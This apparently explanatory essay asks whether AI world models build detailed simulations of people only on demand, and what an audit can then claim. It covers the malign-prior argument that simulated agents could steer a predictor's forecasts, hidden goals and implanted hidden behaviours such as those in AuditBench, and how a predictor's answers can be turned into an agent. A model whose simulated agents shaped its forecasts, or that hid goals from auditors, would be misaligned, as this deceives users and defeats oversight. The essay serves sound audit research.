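# World models that simulate people in detail only on demand, and what an audit of them can claim

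## World models that answer questions about people

A world model is an AI system that has learned enough about how the world works in general to answer questions about it. The questions may be about storms or drug trials, but very often they are about people, because people cause much of what anyone wants to forecast. The predictor is the trained part of the system, which takes a question and returns a probability or some other answer. A query is one question put to the predictor, together with all the background the user supplies.

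A description of how the world works can be short even when using it to answer questions takes a lot of computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, though no computer can work out perfect play from them. A world model may likewise hold a compact description of some part of the world and do most of the computation only when it receives a query.

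### How Scientist AI answers a query

The same 2025 paper proposed a design called Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI safety organisation LawZero are now building. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design most fully. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

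A query is a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is the statement, and the Predictor outputs a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability you would get by starting with a broad distribution over theories of the world and updating it correctly on the whole dataset. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so its output depends only on the current query.

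Most text is good evidence only of what somebody said, so LawZero plans to rewrite its sources before training on them. Direct measurements and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a source made a claim on a given date, and the truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor never observes and has to infer. No dataset contains a direct observation of an intention, so Bengio and colleagues also class statements about agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, which means they can generally be given a probability at best.

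A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might help answer the query. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are, and the system averages its answer over them.

The Scaffold, ordinary code that controls what the system releases, surrounds both. LawZero gives the example of a query about whether a given procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the harms on its designers' list, and the Scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead. The Predictor has finished its computation before the Scaffold withholds anything, so suppressing an answer does not undo whatever the Predictor had to model to reach it.

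### Modelling an agent and being one

Bengio and LawZero want a Predictor that has no goals of its own but can predict people and machines that do have goals, including their planning and deceptions. These two aims are compatible but easy to confuse.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) defines an agent as a system that combines intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data is not goal-directed, but one that artificially counts one category double is. A system can also acquire preferences that nobody put there, and LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the result implicit agency.

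A predictor with a stake in the outcome could be accurate because it caused what it predicted. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The proposed remedy is to exclude from training any signal about what the predictions cause when someone acts on them.

Even if the remedy works perfectly and the Predictor has no goals, it may still have to work out what something that wants to win would do in order to predict a chess engine's next move. The goal of winning belongs to the system being predicted. Evidence that a predictor has no goals is therefore no evidence that it computes no detailed models of things that have them, so an auditor would still need to investigate those models separately.

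The essay *weeping agents* disputes the separation, claiming that anything that holds the image of an agent becomes an agent. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since a chess commentator can work out Black's best plan without playing for Black. A narrower version has some merit. If an output closely follows a modelled agent's choices, whoever acts on the output is in part carrying out those choices. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the clearest case, in which a user repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and has other software execute each answer. The user has then built an agent out of a predictor that has no goals, and this can happen without the predictor malfunctioning.

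### A ferry, a harbour board and a draft contract

Suppose a predictor serves a port city with a million residents and a five-member harbour board, and somebody asks it how many people will take the ferry tomorrow. Scientist AI would handle this as a series of statements, such as "more than 30,000 people will take the ferry tomorrow", each with its own probability. A good answer depends on the day of the week, the weather, the season and perhaps the cruise-ship timetable. The predictor can represent the residents by one rate of ferry use, or by a few rates for groups such as commuters and shoppers, without modelling any particular resident or anyone's reasons for crossing. This is a coarse agent model, which describes a person or group by a few summary quantities.

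Another user pastes in a draft contract and asks how the board will vote on it. A coarse model can answer this too, using the board's approval rate of perhaps nine in ten contracts, but that rate is the same for every contract. A better prediction for this draft may require working out that the chair expects the operator to withdraw if the board delays, or that another member wants the dredging work for a local firm, thinks clause 14 rules that out, and is waiting for the treasurer to object first. A detailed agent model is a computation that tracks a particular agent's beliefs, aims and step-by-step reasoning closely enough to pass a stated threshold.

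Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* uses an example from astronomy to distinguish simulation from mere abstraction. Astronomers had to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment to deduce from unexplained irregularities in its orbit that Neptune existed. A detailed model of the chair can likewise leave out nearly everything about that person, as long as what remains tracks the real person from moment to moment through the decision.

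Refinement is the replacement of a coarse agent model by a detailed one while the system is answering a query. Scientist AI's design gives an idea of how it could go. Faced with the draft contract, the Explainer might propose the statement "the chair believes that the operator will walk away if the board delays". Say, with invented numbers, that the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.6, and puts approval at 0.9 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Averaging over the two cases gives

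0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Thirty statements covering the chair's aims, the inferences the chair draws from the draft and the votes the chair expects from four colleagues begin to resemble a detailed model of the chair, while a single statement about one belief is far from detailed enough.

Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator. They describe the exchange between the two as drawing out parts of a causal model that were previously only implicit in the estimator. So the chair's reasoning may not be worked out anywhere until somebody asks about the draft. Since the Predictor keeps no memory, none of that reasoning has to remain in it when the next query comes. The refinement also might not appear in readable sentences. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that the network could hold internal representations that the Explainer never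 expresses, and the equivalent of those thirty steps might take place in those representations.

A trigger query is a query that causes refinement past the threshold. Roughly speaking, the contract question is a trigger query if the extra detail improves the answer enough to justify the extra computation. The ferry question is almost certainly not a trigger query.

### Why people want to rule detailed agents out

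A model that reproduces how the chair reasons may also reproduce what the chair would conclude from signs of being inside a forecast. The real chair sees no such signs, but the modelled chair might if the scene around it lacks detail or is inconsistent. It might then act on the belief that it is simulated and vote with the forecast's readers in mind. The prediction would be wrong about the real board, and at worst the modelled chair's aims would have shaped an answer that the city is about to spend money on.

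Nobody has shown that a working predictor does this. The best-known argument that it could happen concerns an idealised predictor. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a predictor that uses every computer program that might have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. A very short program can specify an entire universe with simple laws. In some of those universes, agents with preferences arise and gradually gain control over more of what happens, including the part of their universe that the predictor reads as its forecast. The simulated agents would therefore have some influence over the predictions.

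*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* sets out a respectable objection (the original argument is by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano). The objection is that a predictor that gives weight to being inside a simulation, and to interference from whoever runs it, may simply be reasoning well. If so, people should take the possibility just as seriously, and "attack" is the wrong word. The essay's author once found this objection persuasive but has since partly abandoned it.

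Bengio and colleagues answered the worry differently in 2025. In Scientist AI, every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" reduce that probability about a thousandfold. Elaborate scheming would also use up computation that the network needs for accuracy. This is a good reply when someone would have to write the agent into the theory. It is weaker against the agents in the idealised argument, because a short program for a lawful universe produces its inhabitants without listing them, although no real predictor could run such a universe. The reply has hardly any force against a detailed model of the harbour board. The chair exists, the data are partly about the chair, and describing the chair's beliefs improves predictions of the vote enough to outweigh the penalty for a longer theory. Bengio and colleagues say that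 the threat needs more research.

The modelled agent may also be an AI system. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn of potentially fatal safety problems when a predictive model predicts the output of other AI systems without its users' knowledge. If the operator bidding for the harbour contract negotiates through an AI system, forecasting the final terms may involve modelling that system, which could be more capable than anyone on the board and have worse intentions. Some also hold, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person could itself be a person with moral standing.

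LawZero's formal safety case concerns hidden goals in the Predictor itself, and LawZero does not promise a predictor free of detailed agents. Fornasiere and colleagues do suggest barring users of a public version from asking about the behaviour of agents, with another instance of the system filtering out such queries. They intend this to prevent misuse, but it would also block the question about the board's vote. It might not catch "Dredging at berth 4 will begin before June", which mentions nobody but may depend entirely on how five people vote.

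### What a static audit examines

Suppose the city wants to claim that its predictor contains no detailed agents. It could try to support the claim with a static audit, an examination done once, before the system goes into use. The auditors might inspect the weights, the numbers that training leaves in the network, or observe the system's behaviour on a fixed set of queries. Because of refinement, either method can miss a detailed agent. If the system builds a detailed model of the chair only while answering a particular query, the auditors won't find that model fully worked out in the weights beforehand, and a fixed set of queries shows only the computations that those queries cause.

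Say the auditors choose the second method and put a thousand ferry questions to the predictor. They vary the date and the route, and they add fog, a public holiday and a bus strike. They measure the computation behind every answer and find no detailed agent in any of them. This is a useful finding about ferry questions. But the predictor can answer all thousand from the same few passenger rates, so the later questions mostly repeat the earlier tests, and none of the answers depends on what the chair of the harbour board believes. The auditors have not asked the contract question, whose answer may depend on those beliefs.

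## Defining a detailed agent and stating the claim precisely

The auditors who found no detailed agent across a thousand ferry questions must have had some idea of what would count as one. Unless they define it as a number with a cut-off, nobody can repeat or dispute the audit.

### The detail score and the threshold

While answering a query q, the predictor may represent several agents, such as the chair, the other four board members and the company bidding for the contract. Write d(a, q) for the detail with which the computation tracks agent a. The detail score of the query is the highest of these values:

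D(q) = max over a of d(a, q).

An agent model counts as detailed if its score is at least the threshold τ, so q is a trigger query when D(q) ≥ τ. The definition uses the maximum score because the average over a million coarsely modelled residents and one closely modelled chairperson could fall below τ.

Choosing d is the hard part. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether something is an agent or how strongly it pursues a goal, and these are possible candidates. Three invented cases help to compare them. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it. An average commuter takes the ferry on 18 days out of 20, with no pattern to the two days off. The chair approves 18 draft contracts out of 20 and rejects the two that would have raised fares. A useful score should be low for the thermostat and the commuter, and high for a model that works through the chair's reasoning.

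### Scoring an agent by its choices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain the same system either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn both kinds of explanation into predictions. A "device" responds to its immediate situation by a rule, with some random error. An "agent" picks the best action for some goal, with an unknown rate of mistakes. Averaging over all the devices gives a likelihood M_d for the observed actions, and averaging over all the goals and error rates gives M_g. With even prior odds,

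P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was a device rounded to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as likely as the device explanation. A roundabout trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps instead of 36, but the triangle was still classified as an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach.

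Their formulas also distinguish the commuter from the chair, although both have a record of 18 to 2. A device that ignores the circumstances gives either sequence of choices a likelihood of 18! × 2! / 21!, or 1 in 3,990. The goal of taking the ferry gives the commuter's choices the same likelihood, because it doesn't predict which two days will be the exceptions, so the probability of an agent is exactly one half. The goal of keeping fares down predicts all twenty of the chair's votes, including the two rejections, and gives them a likelihood of 1 in 21, so the odds are 190 to 1 in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple descriptions.

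MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the best-fitting goal explains a set of choices. For a given goal, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves each possible level of success. They then take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real choices, and measure how far it beats a uniformly random guess. For a goal U and actual behaviour π, the score is

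MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/|D|) ) ],

where D runs over the decisions, |D| is the number of options in each, and π′ runs over the most-random behaviours. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

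MEG compares a goal with pure chance, not with the best mechanical explanation, so regular habits also score above zero. If taking the ferry counts as the commuter's goal, the commuter scores 0.37 a day, or 7.4 over the twenty days. The thermostat and the chair both score the maximum of 13.9 over twenty choices. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so the thermostat's score will exceed the chair's at its twenty-first temperature reading.

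When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a flexible class of possible goals. The search may miss the best one, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the score. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to show that a score is below τ, because the true score may be above τ even when the lower bound is below it. The score can also be misleadingly low if the auditor leaves out the variable that the system is steering.

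Both measures use only choices. An auditor could record the modelled chair's choices by giving the predictor twenty drafts and noting which vote it predicts for each. However, a predictor that had learned the single rule "the chair rejects fare rises" would give the same twenty answers as one that worked through the chair's reasoning. Orseau and colleagues accept the equivalent result for the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. They argue that there is a strong case for describing the network as wanting to win, even though it only reacts to the current position. That is reasonable for deciding whether to call something an agent, but to find out how much detail went into an answer, the auditor has to look inside the computation.

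### Reading beliefs from activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular query. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from activations.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in small mazes, and trained probes to recover the model's picture of each maze. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% made sense on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often acting sensibly on a wrong belief.

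Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to recover the model's next ten moves. The decoder had to output all ten at once so that it could not work out a route for itself one move at a time. Using activations taken before the model began reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% by chance, so the activations contained a little of the plan.

An auditor using only linear probes would have missed most of the map. Timing also matters, because the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning. These probes recovered the beliefs of a model that was itself navigating, whereas the harbour auditor wants to know the beliefs of someone the predictor is modelling.

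A model's goal can also be readable for a moment without being stored for long. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model writing code in several steps. They took the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and had the same model describe them in words. The description matched the next step at least 90% of the time, three tokens (words or parts of words) before the model began writing that step. They explain that the model works out its current goal again from the prompt as it writes, because it has no way to carry the goal forward.

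### Altering a belief and checking the answer

A probe may recover information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. For example, a probe might guess "wants low fares" from the chair's name alone. To find out whether a belief affects the answer, researchers alter its representation and check whether the answer changes as it should.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked a model what one character believes a container holds. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied chosen activations from one run into the other, and compared the new answer with the answer predicted by a step-by-step hypothesis about how the model tracks beliefs. In one example, the original answer was "coffee" and the other story's answer was "tea". Copying activations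 from the last layers changed "coffee" to "tea". Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The hypothesis had predicted this, because at that depth the model holds a pointer to one of the drinks in the story and has not yet fetched the drink's name. The effect appeared consistently across 80 cases.

If a hypothesis predicts an unexpected answer and the model gives it, that is strong evidence that the model uses the representation. For the harbour board, an auditor could replace the activations that represent the chair's belief that the operator will walk away with the corresponding activations from a run in which the chair expects the operator to stay. The probability of approval should then fall from 0.9 to about 0.4, using the invented figures from earlier.

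This suggests a workable definition of d. The auditor lists the beliefs, aims and reasoning steps that would explain an agent's decision, and d is the number of them that change the answer as predicted when the auditor alters them. A count is better than a percentage, which would give 100% to a model that tracked one belief correctly and had only that belief on its list. Suppose the chair's list has twenty items and fourteen pass, which puts the chair above a threshold τ of 12. The thermostat can score at most 2, for its reading and its setting. The commuter scores 0 if the predictor represents commuters by a rate of ferry use.

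The test can give false alarms. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads respond to an out-of-date photograph, and to a copy of a list in a computer program after the original has changed. The patterns of effects across heads correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 between the three tasks. Pushing the heads in a direction derived from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than pushing them in a direction derived from beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. Either way, a detector that relied on these heads could mistake an out-of-date ferry timetable for an agent, so the auditor should pair each query about a mistaken person with one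 about an out-of-date timetable.

The test can also miss an item on the chair's list if the network represents it in more places than the auditor altered. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to move the goal or the navigator in the maze, the model's choices changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. Sen Sharma and colleagues could cut their 122 heads off from the task description without much harm to the model's performance, which dropped sharply only when they cut off 250.

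### Measures from active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which organisms act to bring what they observe into line with what they expect and prefer. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to compare degrees of agency. Their measure is empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action A can carry about its next observation O:

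empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A_t; O_{t+1}).

They calculate empowerment for a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue that reveals which arm has the cheese. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start and 0 bits once the agent is stuck in an arm. After the agent visits the cue, empowerment is 1.585 bits, because all three possible actions now lead to different expected observations.

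The chair's empowerment depends on how the other four board members vote. If they split two against two, the chair's vote decides the contract and empowerment is 1 bit. If they split three against one, empowerment is 0 bits, however elaborate the chair's reasoning. It would be 1 bit again if the observations included the published list of votes. Wilson and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the choice of observations in a standard version of their maze, where a finer description of the observations puts empowerment at its maximum from the start.

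Two related proposals are further from practical use. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an ideal agent by a balance of curiosity and empowerment. The score is the distance between a system's reward function and the ideal agent's, after both are adjusted to remove differences that don't affect behaviour. Kapelko concedes that the definition has weak formal foundations. Since the ideal is the same for everyone, closeness to it is also little evidence of how well a model tracks this chair.

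Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent the agents inside a network as probability distributions and combine them by a weighted geometric average. They prove, for instance, that with only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different beliefs cannot both benefit from combining. The theory describes how subagents combine, but an auditor could not use it alone to find them, because different subagents can produce the same result. With equal weights, a final probability of 0.75 could come from subagents at 0.9 and 0.5 or from two subagents that both hold 0.75.

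On the invented figures, the usable measures rank the three cases differently:

| Measure | Thermostat | Average commuter | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an agent (Orseau and colleagues) | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| MEG over twenty choices (MacDermott and colleagues) | 13.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| Empowerment over the outcome, in bits (Wilson and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 if the others have settled the vote |
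| Altered items that change the answer as predicted (τ = 12) | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The chair ranks highest in the first and last rows, but it would also rank highest in the first row for a predictor that had learned only the rule about fares. The count is the best candidate for D(q), although it takes the most work.

### Whether agency is only in the description

The measures may disagree this much because there is nothing definite to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse running through a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

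In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that any measurement of agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C fits the description of something that wants 20°C.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice of measure matters, but a claim can depend on a frame of reference and still be testable. Speed is relative, for example, and police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. The city's auditors need to state which computation they examined, which items were on their lists, how they altered those items and where they set τ, but they don't need a final theory of agency. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical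 tools if users make the assumptions prominent.

The objection does give a good reason to fix the measure before testing. An auditor who can choose the frame afterwards can often get the result they want. For example, the chair's odds of 190 to 1 assumed a single candidate goal. Spreading the prior evenly over 190 candidate goals could remove nearly all of that advantage.

### Testing the detector on planted positives

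Altering twenty items for every agent in every query would take far too long, so the auditors would screen queries with a faster detector, such as a probe, that flags likely cases of D(q) ≥ τ. The absence of flags is informative only if the detector would have flagged a detailed agent that was present. The detector's sensitivity is the share of real positives that it flags. To measure it, the auditors need queries that they know produce detailed agents. Nobody has a ready supply, so they have to create some, which are called planted positives.

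The auditors could invent a board chair, describe the chair's beliefs and aims in the query, and write drafts for which no general approval rate gives the right answer. They could then train a copy of the predictor to reason through the description, and use the slower test to confirm that at least twelve items affect its answers. If the detector flags 16 of 20 such planted cases, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, and it would miss about one in five detailed agents. Without planted cases, the auditors could not distinguish this detector from one that never flags anything.

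*AuditBench* (2026) applies the same idea to 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. Tools that performed well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator, and success varied greatly with how the behaviours were implanted. The harbour auditors should therefore plant positives in several ways and measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results.

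The planted cases need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before relying on them. A model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If the harbour auditors' twenty planted positives failed at the same rate, a perfect detector would flag only about eleven and so look mediocre.

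Even good planted positives may not resemble what ordinary training produces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that works on implanted behaviours also works on naturally occurring ones. The auditors should therefore treat their 80% as optimistic.

They should also measure false alarms. Suppose one query in a thousand is a trigger query, and the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 100,000 queries, it would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag nearly 2,000, so every flag would need to be checked with the slower test.

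### Three claims about the same predictor

"This system contains no detailed agents" could mean any of three things.

- The weights claim is that the stored weights contain no detailed agent model, according to a stated test of the weights.
- The share claim is that, for queries drawn from a stated distribution P, the probability that D(q) ≥ τ is at most ε.
- The family claim is that D(q) < τ for every query q in a stated family Q.

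The family claim implies the share claim, even with ε = 0, for any distribution that draws only from Q. If the distribution sometimes draws queries outside Q, the share claim still holds as long as ε is at least the probability of drawing one.

The share claim does not imply the family claim. Suppose the city's predictor receives a million queries a year, one in 10,000 concerns a draft contract, and all of these are trigger queries. The share claim is true with ε = 0.001, yet the predictor builds a detailed model of somebody a hundred times a year. The share claim rules out D(q) ≥ τ for any single query whose probability exceeds ε. "When is the last ferry?" might be that probable, but a contract whose exact wording nobody has entered before is unlikely to be. Setting ε to zero would extend the claim to every query with a positive probability under P, but a finite sample alone cannot establish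 this stronger claim.

Because of refinement, the weights claim implies neither the family claim nor the share claim. The weights claim is true if the weights hold only a general method for working out what people would do. But when a query supplies the draft contract and the minutes of the last five meetings, the predictor may apply that method to the chair and reach D(q) = 14. The family claim is then false for any family that includes this query, and the share claim is false if such queries are more common than ε. Experiments by Prakash and colleagues show a small version of this in a real model. The characters and their drinks came from the prompt, and the model retrieved a character's belief only when the question required it.

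The other claims also don't imply the weights claim. The weights might hold a detailed model of a former mayor, learned from decades of speeches, that no ferry question brings into use. The share and family claims could then be true of ferry questions even though the weights claim was false.

"We found nothing in the weights" is weaker still, because it may only mean that the test was poor. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance, although the networks had learned different tasks. An analysis of the weights could support the family claim only if it proved a limit on D(q) for every query in Q. This would require working out everything the weights could compute in response to those queries, which is much harder than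 searching the weights for an agent already there.

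## Why a question can call up a detailed agent

Modeling one person in detail improves the answer to the contract question far more than the answer to the ferry question, and a simple calculation shows how much more.

### When a detailed model pays for itself

Suppose that training penalises the predictor for the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, and for the computation it uses. Suppose also that refining one person adds a penalty of 0.001, in the same units as the squared error. This value is invented, but any value between 10⁻¹² and 0.03 would lead to the same result.

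Each of the city's N = 1,000,000 residents will either take the ferry tomorrow or not. The coarse model treats these choices as independent toss-ups, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and forecasts that half the city will travel. The expected squared error of that share is 0.25/N, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the predictor modelled one resident so well that it knew what that person would do, the error would fall by

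0.25/N² = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

Even with a perfect model, the penalty for adding detail is four billion times the error removed, and an imperfect model would remove less. Refining all million residents would give the same ratio, with a penalty of 1,000 for removing an error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The board has five members, and a contract passes if at least three vote for it. If all five are toss-ups, the coarse forecast is 1/2 and the expected squared error is 0.25. Suppose the predictor works out how the chair will vote. If the chair will vote yes, the contract needs two of the other four votes, and its chance rises to 11/16. If the chair will vote no, it needs three of the four, and its chance falls to 5/16. The forecast moves by 3/16 either way, so the expected error falls by

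(3/16)² = 9/256 ≈ 0.035.

This is 35 times the price, so only the contract question causes refinement.

The same rule covers both cases. Let Y be the quantity that the query asks about and Z be whatever the detailed model would reveal. Refinement pays when

Var(E[Y | Z]) > cost.

The left side measures how much the forecast would vary with the detailed model's output. If the forecast would be the same whatever the chair thinks, modelling the chair wastes computation.

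The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as the number of people involved. If a query asks what share of a council will vote yes, refining one member is no longer worthwhile once the council has more than 15 members. If it asks whether a majority will vote yes, refinement is worthwhile for councils of up to 159, because a single vote can decide a close result. The coarse model's confidence also matters. Once it gives approval a probability of 0.999, as it may for many routine contracts, the remaining expected error is just under 0.001, which is too small to justify any added detail.

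One detailed model can also make the next one more valuable. After the chair, modelling a second board member in detail reduces the error by another 0.035 on average, and the remaining three reduce it by 0.039, 0.047 and 0.094, since each vote matters more when fewer of the others are uncertain. If the penalty for each detailed model rises to 0.04, modelling the chair alone is no longer worthwhile, but modelling all five members adds a penalty of 0.20 and removes the entire error of 0.25. An auditor who estimated the benefit of one detailed model at a time would wrongly conclude that this query was safe.

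### Errors that the whole city shares

The ferry calculation assumed that residents decide independently. If their choices have an average correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of the share is

0.25/N + 0.25ρ(1 − 1/N).

The first term shrinks as the city grows, but the second hardly changes.

Suppose a ferry catches fire with passengers aboard, for the first time in the city's history, and somebody asks how many people will travel the next day. The predictor has learned rates for fog, holidays and bus strikes, but none for a ferry fire. It might consider it equally likely that 30% or 70% of people will travel, depending on whether they decide that the other boats are safe. The variance of that share is then 0.04, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.16, and both figures would be about the same for a city of ten million.

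The predictor could reduce this error by modelling one typical resident who has read the news, knows that the remaining boats are of the same make, and has no other way to get to work. If this identified which of the two shares was right, the gain would outweigh the extra computation by a factor of 40. Removing only a tenth of the error would still be worthwhile. So a question about a million people can be a trigger query, even though it names nobody and its answer is only a total.

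This requires the shared uncertainty to be about how people will think. Rain also affects everybody at once, but a better weather forecast reduces that uncertainty. Precedent also matters, because after a few ferry fires the predictor could learn a rate for them and go back to a coarse model.

The typical resident in this example is a composite rather than a real person. An auditor can still test the composite in the usual way, by changing its belief about the boats and checking whether the forecast changes. Anyone who claims that a system contains no detailed agents should say whether composites count.

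The rule describes what training rewards, and no one has shown a network carrying out this comparison. A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation on each word whether or not detail would help, so simulating a person in detail mostly takes up capacity that the network could have used for something else. Training could still devote capacity to it because contract questions are common, and the network might then run the same machinery on a ferry question without using any more capacity or computation. The rule fits better when a system writes out its reasoning, since every additional step takes more computation. It is a good guide to where an auditor should look first, but a small calculated gain doesn't prove that a query is safe.

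### From a query to a detailed model

One way to build up a model of the chair is to sample more and more unobserved statements about the same person, as Scientist AI's Explainer might. In the earlier example, there was a 60% chance that the chair expected the operator to walk away, and that belief raised the probability of approval from 0.4 to 0.9. Settling the matter would reduce the expected error by

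0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.06,

which is sixty times the price. The next statement might concern why the chair believes it, and the one after that what the chair would do about it. Twenty yes-or-no statements have about a million combinations, so the system would have to sample some of them. Each sample would be a connected account of what the chair believes, wants and infers.

But proposing statements doesn't create evidence. If the predictor has no information bearing on the chair's belief, its probability stays at 0.6 and the forecast at 0.70, no matter how detailed the account becomes. Working through the cases may correct a careless first estimate, but the large gains require information about this particular person.

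A query can include that information. A user who pastes in the chair's letters, voting record and speeches supplies most of what a detailed model needs. At the extreme, a query could contain a whole program that simulates somebody.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested a version of this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours, and they also completed surveys. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's material into the prompt and told a language model to answer as that person would. They have since rerun the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results on 150 questions from a standard social survey:

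| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version became known for finding that simulations built from interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers, a figure *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites. The current figures are 87% for the interview alone and 92% for the combined material.

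The model had the same weights for every participant and no special training for the study, so whatever it represented about a particular person came largely from the prompt. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with a generic one given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographic details agreed with the generic version 75% of the time and with the real person only 61%. With the interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the generic version 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. This is good evidence that the material in a query can replace a stereotype with a simulation specific to the person.

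It is much weaker evidence of a detailed agent model. Decision trees, a simple statistical method that doesn't follow anyone's reasoning, matched 72.6% of the answers after training on other participants' responses to the same questions. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer outright for about one question in ten, and for about four in ten they contained something the model could infer it from. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A few inferences like that would fall far below a threshold of twelve beliefs, aims and reasoning steps.

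A system can also simulate a person in more detail by computing for longer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing its next word. A system that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps and explore different possibilities. It might work out what the operator will do if the board delays, then go back and work out what happens if the board approves.

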